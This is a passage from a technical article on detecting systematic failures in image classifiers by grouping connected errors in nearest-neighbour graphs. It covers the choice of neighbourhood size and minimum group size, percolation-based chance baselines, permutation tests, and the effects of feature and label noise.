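The theorems also address a different problem, recovering regions of images regardless of how the classifier labels them. The faces in CelebA may well form one continuous cluster, since hair colour, lighting and camera angle all vary gradually. In that case, the correct result under the theorems is a single component. The four failure patterns in the necklace dataset id_1 would then be pieces of one cluster, separated by a low k and by the deletion. They could still be useful groups, but no theorem about recovering clusters would justify them.

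### The fifteen datasets

Nguyen and Nguyen set M to 10 for all 15 datasets but varied k from 7 to 24. The table gives their k and SNR, and the number of errors inside failure patterns, which can be calculated from the SNR.

| Dataset | k | Error rate | SNR | Errors in patterns | Patterns | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| id_1 | 7 | 9% | 0.15 | 75 of 572 | 4 | 19 |
| id_2 | 7 | 18% | 0.22 | 194 of 1,076 | 4 | 49 |
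| id_3 | 7 | 21% | 0.38 | 347 of 1,259 | 7 | 50 |
| id_4 | 7 | 18% | 0.47 | 348 of 1,088 | 3 | 116 |
| id_5 | 8 | 17% | 0.47 | 326 of 1,019 | 8 | 41 |
| id_6 | 11 | 19% | 0.69 | 466 of 1,141 | 6 | 78 |
| id_7 | 10 | 26% | 0.96 | 790 of 1,612 | 4 | 197 |
| id_8 | 16 | 15% | 1.17 | 505 of 937 | 6 | 84 |
| id_9 | 12 | 18% | 1.38 | 609 of 1,051 | 5 | 122 |
| id_10 | 10 | 21% | 1.39 | 758 of 1,304 | 4 | 190 |
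| id_11 | 15 | 24% | 1.75 | 915 of 1,438 | 3 | 305 |
| id_12 | 19 | 18% | 1.85 | 711 of 1,096 | 4 | 178 |
| id_13 | 15 | 17% | 1.91 | 664 of 1,011 | 3 | 221 |
| id_14 | 17 | 19% | 2.19 | 792 of 1,153 | 4 | 198 |
| id_15 | 24 | 26% | 3.78 | 1,229 of 1,554 | 2 | 615 |

The researchers show the patterns themselves for only five datasets (id_1, id_2, id_5, id_8 and id_12). For the others, the number of patterns follows from the share of them that each algorithm found. The shares for id_3 are 0, 0.14 and 0.29, which are rounded multiples of 1/7 and so fit seven patterns. For id_15, every algorithm that gave the same result each time found either none of the patterns or half of them, which points to two.

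The two patterns have 1,229 members between them, so at least one has 615 or more, over a tenth of all the images in the dataset. One group is probably very large and contains most of the errors, while the other is small. When the researchers labelled a random fifth of the images, and did this 30 times, the average share of patterns found was 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Those figures fit 29 runs that found one pattern and one run that found neither. If the two patterns were similar in size and density, some runs should have found both.

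A group of 600 photographs could share a broad trait such as "taken outdoors", but chaining could also have joined several different failures into one group. The only photographs that Nguyen and Nguyen show come from id_1, which has the lowest SNR and the smallest groups in the table. Their visual evidence that failure patterns make sense to people therefore comes from the dataset where the patterns were most likely to make sense.

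The table doesn't isolate the effect of k. The researchers chose a value for each dataset to produce a range of SNRs, so the classifier, the images and k all change from row to row. The four datasets with k = 7 differ by a factor of three in SNR, and id_8 has a lower SNR at k = 16 than id_10 has at k = 10. Measuring the effect of k would require computing the groups for a single dataset at every k from, say, 3 to 30. Nguyen and Nguyen don't report such a sweep. It would take little computation, because 6,000 images have only about 18 million pairwise distances and the same sorted neighbour lists can be used for every k.

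### Neighbourhood size in MCSD

Yu and colleagues tested different values of k, the number of neighbours, in MCSD, their method that searches for a slice with high loss and many internal edges. They used the photographs of blond people in CelebA, with a slice size of 5%, and rescaled the compactness scores to k = 10 to make them comparable.

| k | Accuracy on the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
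| 3 | 21.1% | 4.16 |
| 5 | 20.3% | 5.01 |
| 10 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 15 | 42.1% | 8.13 |
| 20 | 41.4% | 7.60 |
| 30 | 36.8% | 7.98 |
| 50 | 36.8% | 6.73 |
| 100 | 34.2% | 5.66 |

MCSD finds a weakness at every k, since accuracy on the slice is far below the 76.4% for all blond people. Yu and colleagues noticed early on that k = 10 worked well and kept it. They acknowledge that k = 15 gives a slightly more compact slice but prefer 10 because it needs less computation.

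Much of the change at low k probably has little to do with which images count as neighbours. Each image has k outgoing edges, and each edge inside the slice adds λ to MCSD's objective, so edges can contribute up to λk per image. If λ stays the same, raising k also gives coherence more weight relative to loss. The sweep seems to have used λ = 2 throughout, since its row for k = 10 matches the result for that value. One can therefore compare it with the runs in which the researchers fixed k at 10 and changed λ:

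| λk | Changing k, with λ = 2 | Changing λ, with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | k = 5: 20.3% accuracy, compactness 5.01 | λ = 1: 19.6% accuracy, compactness 4.85 |
| 30 | k = 15: 42.1% accuracy, compactness 8.13 | λ = 3: 45.1% accuracy, compactness 7.99 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so a user who adjusts λ to compensate for a change in k might see much less difference than in the sweep, at least between k = 5 and k = 15.

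The fall in compactness at high k is also partly due to the limited size of the slices. A slice of about 150 photographs can easily contain the ten nearest neighbours of most of its members, but it is unlikely to contain the hundred nearest neighbours of each.

The choice of k affects MCSD less than it affects connected components, because the user sets the slice size separately. A higher k can change which photographs are in the slice, but it can't make the slice grow from 19 members to 600. Yu and colleagues report only accuracy and compactness, and two slices could have similar scores but show different people, so it is unknown how many photographs the slices at different values of k share.

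### Choosing k in practice

Other methods have an equivalent setting, usually the number of slices. Konforti and colleagues chose it for CB-SLICE by maximising the accuracy of its auxiliary classifiers. This gave 8 slices for one CelebA model and 16 for another that differed only in how its two parts were trained. For the rival methods, they maximised the silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. That score would be a poor way to choose k, because it favours round, compact groups and would penalise the long, curved ones that connected components are meant to find.

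A better approach is to compute the groups over a wide range of k and see which ones last. For each k, the user records the number of patterns, the size of the largest and the share of errors that belong to any pattern. Errors that are connected at one k stay connected at every higher k, so a group lasts only if it stays separate from the others and keeps roughly the same members. In the nine-image example, {a, b, c} is unchanged from k = 2 to k = 3, which is weak evidence. A group that appears at k = 7 and is nearly unchanged at k = 20 would be much more convincing, because there must be a real gap between it and the other errors.

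If the largest group suddenly doubles in size as k increases, two groups have probably merged. The user can then compare the images in the new group that are farthest apart along the graph's edges. If they have nothing in common apart from being errors, the smaller groups from before the merge describe the errors better. Different groups may also need different values of k, since a sparse kind of image may only form a group at a k that has already merged several denser kinds. The user can record each group at the k where it is most stable instead of using one k for the whole dataset.

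The number of images also matters. If the validation set doubles in size and k stays at 10, each image's ten nearest neighbours will lie closer to it, and groups may break up even though the classifier hasn't changed. Doubling k as well would keep the neighbourhoods about the same size, in line with the finding by Maier and colleagues that the best k grows in proportion to the number of data points. Two teams that use k = 10 on datasets of different sizes are therefore using different standards of closeness.

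A stable group is not necessarily a serious weakness. Fifteen near-identical photographs of one person would stay together over a wide range of k, and so might some groups that arose by chance. The user can also adapt the test in *GH-ESD*, which depends less on exact group boundaries. The user would take new labelled images, sort them by their distance to the nearest member of the group, and check whether the error rate rises as the distance falls. If it rises steeply for the groups found at k = 10 but hardly at all for the merged group at k = 20, the user has a reason from outside the graph to prefer k = 10.

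Researchers could use the planted slices in dcbench to test whether any general rule for choosing k works. For each of several hundred settings, they could compute the groups at every k and measure how well the best group matches the planted slice, counting both the planted errors it misses and the other errors it includes. They would use half the settings to find a rule, such as a multiple of log n, a fixed share of n, or the widest range of k over which a group stays the same, and then test it on the other half. If one rule came close to the best k in most of the test settings, users could choose k before looking at any errors. If the best k varied widely even between datasets of the same size and error rate, no fixed formula would work, and anyone reporting a failure pattern should state the range of k over which it holds.

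## How many connected errors count as evidence

Nguyen and Nguyen set the evidence threshold M at ten linked errors in their experiments. Whether that many indicate a particular weakness depends on how often a classifier without one would produce them.

### What M is for

Besides setting how much evidence is required, M excludes groups that are too small to show a shared trait, although Nguyen and Nguyen warn that a very high M also makes the trait hard to identify. They recommend a low M for users who worry about overlooking a failure, because raising M can only remove patterns.

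In the nine-image example with k = 2, there are three patterns at M = 1, two at M = 2, one at M = 3 (the group {a, b, c}) and none at M = 4. (Nguyen and Nguyen write that every error is its own pattern at M = 1, but under their connectivity criterion linked errors still share one.)

Raising M, the minimum number of connected errors, strengthens the evidence for each reported group but increases the risk of missing a failure. M is also a poor measure of evidence by itself, because a number of connected errors that is unusual in one graph can be common in another.

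### Random errors among nine images

The full graph of the nine images at k = 2 consists of a path of six images, a–b–c–d–e–f, and a triangle of g, h and i. The classifier gets six images wrong. Suppose it made these errors at random. There are 84 ways to choose the three images it gets right, and we can sort these choices by how many of the three images are in the triangle.

| Correct images in the triangle | Arrangements | Arrangements with three or more linked errors |
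|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 45 | 27 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 84 | 66 |

If the triangle contains no correct image, its three errors form a group. If it contains one, the path has four errors and two correct images, and at least three of the errors are in a row in 9 of the 15 possible orders. If it contains two, the path has one correct image, which splits the five errors into at most two runs, so one run has at least three. If it contains all three, every image on the path is an error.

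A group of three or more appears in 66 of the 84 arrangements, or 79%, so a classifier that failed at random would usually produce a group at least as large as {a, b, c}. That group is therefore no evidence of a systematic failure, though it may still be one.

Raising M reduces the chance of a false pattern only slowly. Four or more linked errors appear in 26% of the arrangements, five or more in 8%, and six in 1%. To keep the chance below 5%, the user would have to set M to 6, which requires all the errors to be linked. Raising k increases the chance of a false pattern. At k = 4, five of the errors are linked, but a group at least that large appears in 44 of the 84 random arrangements.

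### When random errors link up

Suppose each image in a graph of 6,000 is misclassified with probability p, regardless of where it lies. The first error in a chain has at most k neighbours in the mutual graph. Each later error has at most k − 1 new neighbours, since one of its edges leads back, so it leads to at most (k − 1)p new errors on average. The chain tends to die out if this product is below 1 and may keep growing if it is above 1.

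Mathematicians call the study of such random networks percolation. *Observables of random spanning trees in random environment* (2025) uses this argument for graphs that lose edges at random, and it works equally well for graphs that lose nodes. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (2026) proves that when edges are lost at random and (k − 1)p = 1 − ε, every component of a large graph with n nodes very probably has at most 9 ln n / ε² nodes.

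Nguyen and Nguyen do not calculate (k − 1)p, but it follows from the values they list. Here are six of their datasets:

| Dataset | k | Error rate p | (k − 1)p | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| id_1 | 7 | 9.4% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| id_2 | 7 | 17.6% | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| id_5 | 8 | 17.0% | 1.19 | 0.47 |
| id_10 | 10 | 21.4% | 1.92 | 1.39 |
| id_12 | 19 | 18.2% | 3.27 | 1.85 |
| id_15 | 24 | 25.8% | 5.94 | 3.78 |

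Only id_1 is below 1. Ranking all 15 datasets by (k − 1)p gives nearly the same order as ranking them by SNR (rank correlation 0.90). We would expect this if many of the errors were linked by chance, but real groups also gain members as k rises, so the correlation isn't conclusive.

A value above 1 does not guarantee that chance alone will produce large groups of errors. Many images in a mutual graph have fewer than k edges, and an image's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, so following an edge may lead only to images already reached. *Site Percolation on Pseudo-Random Graphs* (Diskin and Krivelevich, 2021) gives an extreme example in which the graph consists of separate groups of k + 1 images, each linked to all the others in its group, so no set of linked errors can exceed k + 1 images, however high the error rate.

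*The critical probability for percolation on finite graphs* (Christoph, Morawski and Wigderson, 2026) shows that when edges survive at random, large components start to appear at a probability of about 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. λ lies between the average and maximum number of edges per node, so a crowded part of the graph can produce large groups even when the average is too low to predict them. A user could calculate λ for an image graph, but the result would be only a guide to random errors because the theorem concerns random edges.

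A value below 1 doesn't guarantee small groups either, because the theorems rule out large groups only as n tends to infinity. For randomly chosen nodes in a graph where every node has k edges, Diskin and Krivelevich prove an upper limit on group size of (4/ε²) ln(n/k), where ε is now 1 − kp. For id_1, this is about 230 images, far above M = 10. *Site percolation on non-regular pseudo-random graphs* (2017) restates a looser limit that covers irregular graphs, such as the mutual graph. For id_1, that limit is in the thousands, which is more than the total number of errors.

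For id_1, calculating the worst case directly gives a better estimate. In the worst case, every image has its full seven neighbours and no two neighbourhoods overlap. Adding up the probabilities that a chain of errors stops at ten, eleven, twelve and so on gives a chance of about 3% that any given error is in a group of ten or more. On average, at most about 16 of the 572 errors would be in such groups by chance, but Nguyen and Nguyen found about 75. Errors scattered evenly over the images would not explain this, so of all the datasets, id_1 has the best evidence that its patterns are not accidental.

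But the errors may be uneven simply because the detector errs more on one class than the other. If it misses half of all necklaces and rarely reports one that isn't there, most of its errors are on people who wear necklaces. Among these people p would be 0.5, and (k − 1)p could be as high as 3. Large groups could then form even if the detector missed necklaces at random.

### Testing the size of the largest group

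Statisticians have studied almost the same problem in sensor networks. *Cluster detection in networks using percolation* (Arias-Castro and Grimmett, 2013) considers how to detect a connected set of nodes with unusually high values in a network with a measurement at each node, such as a hazardous-material sensor's reading. Its simplest test deletes every node whose value is below a threshold and measures the largest connected component left. If the value is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the deletion leaves exactly the error graph.

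The analysis makes strong assumptions: the network is a square grid, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the values are independent, with one distribution inside the unusual cluster and another outside it. The results also hold only as the grid becomes very large. Arias-Castro and Grimmett expect them to extend to other networks that resemble a grid, but a neighbour graph in a 512-dimensional feature space may not resemble one.

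On such a grid, the largest chance group grows in proportion to the logarithm of the grid's size when the probability is below a critical value. The one-dimensional case is the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the longest run is usually around nine or ten, so ten heads in a row aren't evidence that the coin is biased. Above the critical value, one chance group takes up a fixed share of the grid.

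No fixed M can suit datasets of every size, because as a network grows, even ten linked errors will eventually turn up somewhere by chance. Arias-Castro and Grimmett point out that when the values are only yes or no, no method can reliably detect a cluster of bounded size in an ever larger network.

They compare their test with the scan statistic, the standard method. A scan goes through many candidate regions, for example all squares of a certain size, and computes

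√|K| · (average value in K − usual average)

for each region K with |K| nodes. The largest result is the test statistic. Spotlight, with its movable region, is closer to a scan than to a component test.

For compact clusters, the component test is "grossly suboptimal" below the critical probability. It works only if the values inside the cluster are higher by some fixed amount, while a scan can detect smaller differences as clusters grow. Suppose a classifier gets 9% of images wrong overall but 15% wrong in a compact region of 400 images. The region has 60 errors instead of the expected 36, a difference of more than four standard deviations, which a scan would probably detect. But with k = 7, (k − 1)p inside the region is only 0.9, so its errors may well remain in small groups.

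The component test does much better on clusters that form a long, thin path, where it needs about as strong a signal as the scan does, partly because such clusters are very hard for any method to detect. It also doesn't require the user to know a cluster's shape, and it runs in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. These properties support using connected groups to look for something like the curved band of tilted photographs, but not for a broad region with a mildly raised error rate.

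Above the critical probability, the component test cannot detect small compact clusters, because random errors form an enormous group that hides them. On a grid, "small" means smaller than roughly the square root of the number of nodes, which would be about 77 for 6,000 images. This failure is a serious possibility when (k − 1)p is as high as in id_15. If random errors would also produce a group of 600, we learn nothing about the classifier from finding one.

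The test is most sensitive just below the critical point. In simulations on a grid of 250,000 nodes, where the critical probability is about 0.593, Arias-Castro and Grimmett set the threshold so that 55% of ordinary nodes survived. They could then reliably detect a square of 10,000 nodes in which 65% survived. A more refined version, which tries many thresholds, still needed a signal three to four times as strong as the scan did, although the scan was given the square's size and shape. Right-or-wrong labels have no threshold to adjust, but a user can approach the critical point by changing k, or by thresholding the loss instead.

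### Setting M by shuffling the errors

Rather than rely on a formula, a user can measure how large chance groups are in the graph at hand. One way to do this, and to check the groups that remain, is as follows:

1. Set aside a random half of the labelled images. Build the mutual graph on the other half and find the groups of linked errors.
2. Keep the graph as it is, but shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the images of each class. Record the size of the largest group of linked errors. Repeat this 999 times.
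3. Set M to the smallest size that the largest group reached in no more than 5% of the shuffles. Keep the real groups that have at least M members.
4. Define a region around each remaining group using only the features. It could include, for example, every image that has a member of the group among its k nearest neighbours in the searched half.
5. Find the images in the set-aside half that fall in the region. Compare the error rate on all of them, right and wrong, with the rate on other images of the same class.

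The shuffles answer the objection that images have fewer than k edges or overlapping neighbourhoods, because they use the actual graph. They also account for clumps that exist before anyone looks at the errors. Linderman, Mishne and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components and Applications in Data Science*, scattered points evenly at random in a square and joined each to its two nearest neighbours. The graph had about 49 separate components for every 1,000 points, although the points had no real clusters. (With more neighbours or more dimensions, the number falls very quickly.)

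Estimating the chance distribution by shuffling the labels loses little. For scan tests, *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) proves that shuffling gives as much power in large samples as knowing the true distribution in advance. That theorem doesn't cover the component test, but shuffling is valid for any statistic if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every reassignment of them would be equally likely if there were no pattern. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) states the same condition for its permutation tests.

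Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail with images. It fails if some classes are harder than others, which is why step 2 shuffles within each class. In the CelebA example, shuffling over everyone would make a large group of blond people count as a discovery merely because blond people are harder to classify. Exchangeability also fails if the data contain near-duplicates. A classifier that gets one photograph of a person wrong will probably get fifteen almost identical ones wrong too, and the shuffles would treat these errors as independent. The user should remove near-duplicates first or shuffle them as a block.

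A user who tries several values of k has more chances to find a large group, so each shuffle must repeat the whole search, including the choice of k. If the shuffled groups contain hundreds of images, no sensible M will help, and the user needs a smaller k.

Passing step 3 shows only that the errors are more concentrated than chance would explain. Steps 4 and 5 are needed to measure how bad the weakness is, because the group contains only misclassified images. They also guard against the completeness problem. *GH-ESD* warns against judging the result by one fixed error rate, since rates vary widely between kinds of image, so the result should be compared with results for similar images of the same class.

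The number of set-aside images limits how much this check can establish. Suppose a region contains 20 of them and the ordinary error rate is 9.4%. Five or more errors would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so five is a reasonable requirement for a single group. But if the region's true error rate is 25%, the classifier will make fewer than five errors about 41% of the time, and the check will miss a real weakness. The user should therefore report the number of images along with the error rate, and treat a failed check on a small region as a reason to collect more images.

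### An audit with decoys

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) test a similar procedure on language models rather than image classifiers. They start with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, they calculate the difference in error rate between the questions that have it and those that do not. They then create decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions, and use the decoys' differences to set a threshold. A property that passes the threshold must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on questions that were not used in the search.

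The JANUS method recovered a weakness deliberately built into a test of 160 questions. The model had to find a code by looking things up in linked tables. It failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Of the ten properties on the list, JANUS confirmed six, five of which involved long chains.

JANUS confirmed none of its candidates on samples from two public benchmarks. A search program called SliceLine found groups with error rates of up to 57% on the first benchmark, where the overall rate was 44%, and up to 93% on the second, where the overall rate was 51%. SliceLine combines several properties, so these groups were not the candidates that JANUS had rejected, and some may be real. In a separate analysis of the second benchmark, one property passed the decoy threshold with a difference of 36 points, but the difference shrank to 5 points on new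 questions. A group of linked errors chosen for its size may also shrink on new data.

Repantis and colleagues also measured how often the procedure finds a pattern when there is none. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times for each test. Between 10% and 23% of the shuffles produced at least one candidate, but only 3% to 9% still had one after the check on new questions. This is good evidence for setting images aside for a similar check, even if the exact rates would differ for connected groups.

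The decoys themselves seem to matter less. An ordinary permutation test with a standard correction for the number of properties selected the same six in the controlled test and none on the benchmarks, with fewer false reports. Shuffling the errors is also more natural for connected groups, because the candidate groups depend on the errors and must be found again after each shuffle.

Because of this caution, JANUS misses most moderate weaknesses. With 55 to 80 questions in each half, it confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the true difference was about 36 points or more, or about 46 with the second benchmark's settings. If an audit of this size confirms nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no systematic failures.

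### Rare failures

A high M also excludes small failures. In id_1, a failure must account for at least ten of the 572 errors, or 1.7%, to form a pattern. In practice it needs more, because some of its errors will not be linked to the rest. If the shuffles raised M to 30, the failure would need more than 5% of the errors.

The DBSCAN study of automotive networks, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, shows how clustering misses rare failures. The researchers made 60 sets of failing images, with 290 failure scenarios in total, such as blur or darkness. They called a scenario infrequent if it made up less than 18% of the failing images in its set. They counted a scenario as covered if at least 90% of the images in some cluster belonged to it. The table compares their recommended combination with two that use K-means.

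| Features and clustering | Frequent scenarios covered | Infrequent scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 features, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| VGG16 features, K-means | 87% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 features, K-means | 77% | 34% |

All three compressed the features to fewer dimensions first. The recommended combination covered over 90% of the scenarios that made up between 5% and 20% of the failing images. None of the combinations did well on scenarios below 5%. DBSCAN has no threshold M, but it only starts a cluster from an image with enough close neighbours, so it may treat a small group as noise, much as Definition 3.1 does.

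Most of the useful clusters were small. With the recommended combination, they ranged from 2 to 76 images, and a threshold of M = 14 would have removed the three quarters that had at most 13. The researchers also cite their earlier user study, in which people could identify the cause of failure from five random images in a cluster. So ten images may be more than a person needs to recognise a shared trait, at least when the cause is as visible as blur. The reason for a higher M is instead that small clusters can form by chance.

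Someone testing a system that detects children left in cars may not want to ignore a group of six errors. Even if the shuffles show that such groups are common by chance, this one may not be harmless. It is better to use a low M to choose which groups to investigate, and then get the evidence from new images. If the six photographs all show a child seat with a bag in it, the tester can collect 50 more such photographs and measure the error rate on them. This takes little work for one group, but a lot if a low M returns hundreds.

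A larger dataset also makes M easier to choose. A kind of failure that produces six errors among 6,000 images should produce about 60 among 60,000. If k stays the same and (k − 1)p is below 1, the largest group formed by chance grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, which is an increase of about a quarter here. The errors from the rare failure can then form a group larger than an M that chance groups seldom reach, provided that the classifier fails often enough on that kind of image to keep them connected.

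## What noisy features and noisy labels do to the groups

Shuffling the errors over a graph shows how large chance groups become, but it takes the features and the true labels as given. Either can be faulty, and people call both faults "noise", a word that Nguyen and Nguyen use for something else. Three things need separate names:

- Unlinked errors are misclassified images outside any failure pattern. They are the "noise" in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).
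- Feature noise is variation in the features that has nothing to do with the trait the errors share.
- Label noise consists of wrong "true" labels. If a blond person's label is "not blond", the correct answer "blond" counts as an error.

The number of unlinked errors depends on k and M as well as on the data. (One table by Nguyen and Nguyen lists the "noise magnitude" of the datasets with the lowest SNR as "Low", although these datasets have the largest share of unlinked errors.) Feature noise and label noise can both raise the SNR by linking errors that have nothing in common, so a high SNR does not show that the data are clean.

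### How misplaced images split and merge groups

In the nine-image example, a, b and c form the only failure pattern at k = 2 and at k = 3. Suppose feature noise moves c from 2.1 to 2.9. With k = 2, the two nearest neighbours of c are now d and e. The edge between b and c disappears because b is no longer among c's two nearest neighbours, even though c is still among b's. The errors now form the groups {a, b}, {c}, {e, f} and {h}. No failure pattern is left, and the SNR drops from 1 to 0.

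Now c is back in place and h is misplaced at 3.4 instead of 11, perhaps because the photograph is blurred. With k = 3, h and c are among each other's three nearest neighbours, and so are h and e. The chain a–b–c–h–e–f links all six errors. Misplacing one image therefore gives the best possible SNR, because no error is left outside the pattern.

A single path between two groups is enough to merge them, while a group splits only when noise cuts every path between two of its parts. Splits are therefore the main danger at a low k, where many errors are connected to their group by a single edge, and bridges between groups are the main danger at a high k. Manifold compactness is less fragile because it averages over all the edges in a slice, so one stray edge barely changes it.

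### Two groups in 512 dimensions

Suppose two equally large groups of images lie 4 units apart in one direction, and every coordinate of every image contains independent noise with a variance of 1. For two images from the same group, the difference in each coordinate has a variance of 2, so its square has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Over d coordinates, the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). For two images from different groups, the gap adds 4² = 16 to the mean.

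| Dimensions | Average squared distance within a group | Standard deviation | Added by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 16 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |

The gap equals nearly two standard deviations in 10 dimensions, which makes it easy to detect, but only a quarter of one in 512. If each group has 3,000 images and k is 10, about 30% of an image's nearest neighbours will come from the wrong group in 512 dimensions, compared with about 4% in 10. In 512 dimensions, there would be so many links between the two groups that a mutual graph would almost certainly join them, even though each group would still have a compactness of about 7 out of 10.

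The features still contain the information needed to separate the groups. A cut halfway across the gap puts 97.7% of the images on the correct side, however many dimensions there are. Euclidean distance loses this information because it gives the one useful direction the same weight as each of the other 511.

Rescaling can make the problem worse. Nguyen and Nguyen divide each activation by its standard deviation before they measure distances. If the gap lies along a single feature, that feature has a variance of 5, with 1 from the noise and 4 from the gap. The other features have a variance of 1, so rescaling doesn't change them. Dividing the feature with the gap by √5 reduces the gap's contribution to the squared distance from 16 to 3.2.

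Rescaling also inflates features that hardly vary. Suppose an activation equals 1 in six of 6,000 images and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.03, so after rescaling it adds about 1,000 to the squared distance between any of the six and any image outside the six, roughly as much as the other 511 features combined. If the activation responds to something irrelevant, such as a reflection, it separates the six images from their proper neighbours. A user can compute the groups with and without rescaling and check which ones appear both times.

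Real features are not as bad as this example, because they are correlated. A set of 512 activations may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways they vary. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 real datasets and got about 12 for a set of handwritten digits with 240 features. If a classifier's activations have a similarly low intrinsic dimension, their neighbour graph will behave more like the 10-dimensional case, although rescaling may add some of the noise back.

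### Hubs and isolated images

Feature noise affects some images much more than others. In a high-dimensional space, a few images (hubs) are near neighbours of very many others, and some (antihubs) are near neighbours of none. Radovanović and colleagues measure this by counting, for each point, how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, but the counts become very uneven as the number of dimensions grows. With 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts (0 for a symmetric distribution) was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

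This happens because points near the centre of a cloud are closer to all the others, and this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. In the 512-dimensional example, an image's squared distance from the centre of its group averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An image two standard deviations closer, at 448, has an average squared distance of 960 to members of its own group and 976 to members of the other group. The squared distance between typical members of that other group is 1,024, so this image is more likely to be among their nearest neighbours than most of their own group are.

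The effect is weaker in real data, and it follows the intrinsic dimension more closely than the number of features. Across the 50 datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of features. When Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values of each feature among the points, which destroys the correlations between features, the skewness for the handwritten digits rose from 1.0 to 3.1. Hubs also appear when the points come from two distributions, as in the example. *Mitigating dimensionality effects with robust graph constructions for testing* (2023) reports that the five largest hubs gained many edges as the dimension rose from 5 to 500, while the average number of edges hardly changed.

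A mutual graph limits hubs because no image can have more than k edges. For this reason, Ozaki, Shimbo and colleagues (2011), in *Using the Mutual k-Nearest Neighbor Graphs for Semi-supervised Classification*, recommend mutual graphs for text. But the limit also leaves other images with fewer edges. Suppose k is ten and 200 images have the same hub among their ten nearest neighbours. The hub can link to at most ten of them, so at least 190 lose one of their ten possible edges. An image whose nearest neighbours are mostly hubs may end up with very few edges.

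An antihub has no edges, because no other image has it among its nearest neighbours. If the classifier gets an antihub wrong, the error cannot join a failure pattern at that k, whatever it has in common with other errors. Radovanović and colleagues found that antihubs tend to be outliers. Classifiers often fail on such unusual images. Some of the roughly 500 unlinked errors in id_1, the necklace dataset, may therefore belong to real groups that the graph could not connect. The number of errors that had no edges even before the correct images were deleted would give an idea of how many, but Nguyen and Nguyen don't report it.

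Hubs tend to have other hubs as their nearest neighbours, so when the features have many dimensions, the mutual edges are probably concentrated among the most average images. Errors among these images may be connected simply because the images are average. The label shuffles account for this because they don't change the graph.

Methods for reconnecting isolated images come from work with other aims. Ozaki and colleagues found that mutual graphs often break into many small components, and Dalmia and Sia (2021), in *Clustering with UMAP*, warn that raising k is not guaranteed to help. Both add edges from a spanning tree, which connects all the points using the shortest or strongest links available. Dalmia and Sia tested this on pictures of clothing, which they compressed to two dimensions and clustered. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the true classes was 0.615 with an ordinary neighbour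 graph, 0.669 with a mutual graph in which each isolated image was joined to its nearest neighbour, and 0.693 with a mutual graph plus the fewest tree edges needed to connect it.

Using a spanning tree to find failure patterns would be a mistake, because its edges connect groups that the mutual graph had kept apart. Joining only the isolated images to their nearest neighbours is safer, but it doesn't help when an error's nearest neighbour is a correctly classified image, because the new edge is removed along with that image.

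### Deleting sparse points before looking for groups

Maier and colleagues have a procedure for data in which stray points fill the space between clusters. They define clusters as connected regions where the density of points is above a chosen level, and treat everything else as background. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build the neighbour graph, mutual or symmetric, on all the points.
2. Estimate the density around each point, for example with a kernel density estimate, which gives more weight to closer points.
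3. Delete every point whose estimated density is below a threshold, along with its edges.
4. Find the connected components of what remains.
5. Drop the components with fewer than δn points, where n is the sample size and δ is a small fraction.

They prove that with a suitable k and enough data, this very probably gives one component per cluster, possibly with a few background points attached. They write that without the third step, the graph would show the whole space as one component. The fifth step removes outliers and small clusters that arise by chance.

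Nguyen and Nguyen follow nearly the same steps. The major difference is that they delete points based only on whether they are classified correctly, never on density. They remove correctly classified images even in dense regions. Misclassified strays between two groups remain and can connect them. The theorem by Brito and colleagues that they cite in support covers only the noise-free case, in which empty space separates the clusters, so it guarantees nothing about data with strays.

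The size limits also differ. Maier and colleagues set theirs as a share of the sample, so it rises as the dataset grows, whereas M stays at 10. In their proof, the probability that a real cluster falls below the limit, or that too many background points remain around the clusters, is at most 2e^(−δn/8). This bound is 57% with a limit of 10 points and 5% with a limit of 30. The bound is probably loose, but the proof doesn't guarantee much with a limit of 10.

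A user of Definition 3.1 could also delete images in sparse regions. This would be easy with a handful of dimensions, but with 512 the density estimates would be nearly useless. In the asymptotic version of their theorem, Maier and colleagues let the error in the density estimate shrink in proportion to (log n / n)^(2/(d+4)). For 6,000 images, this factor is 0.11 in two dimensions, 0.39 in ten and 0.97 in 512, so in 512 dimensions even thousands of images hardly improve the estimate.

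Even with good density estimates, a strict threshold would delete some of the failures that the user is looking for, because unusual kinds of image lie in sparse regions. The deletion would also miss some bridges. In the nine-image example, the misplaced h landed in a crowded spot right next to d, so its density would have been high.

### Testing different features

If the features don't encode the trait that a group of errors shares, no choice of k will bring the group together. Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters for their slice-finding method, MCSD, by running it on CelebA with features from three networks: CLIP with a ViT-B/32 architecture, which they normally use; CLIP with a ResNet-50 architecture; and a ResNet-50 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs.

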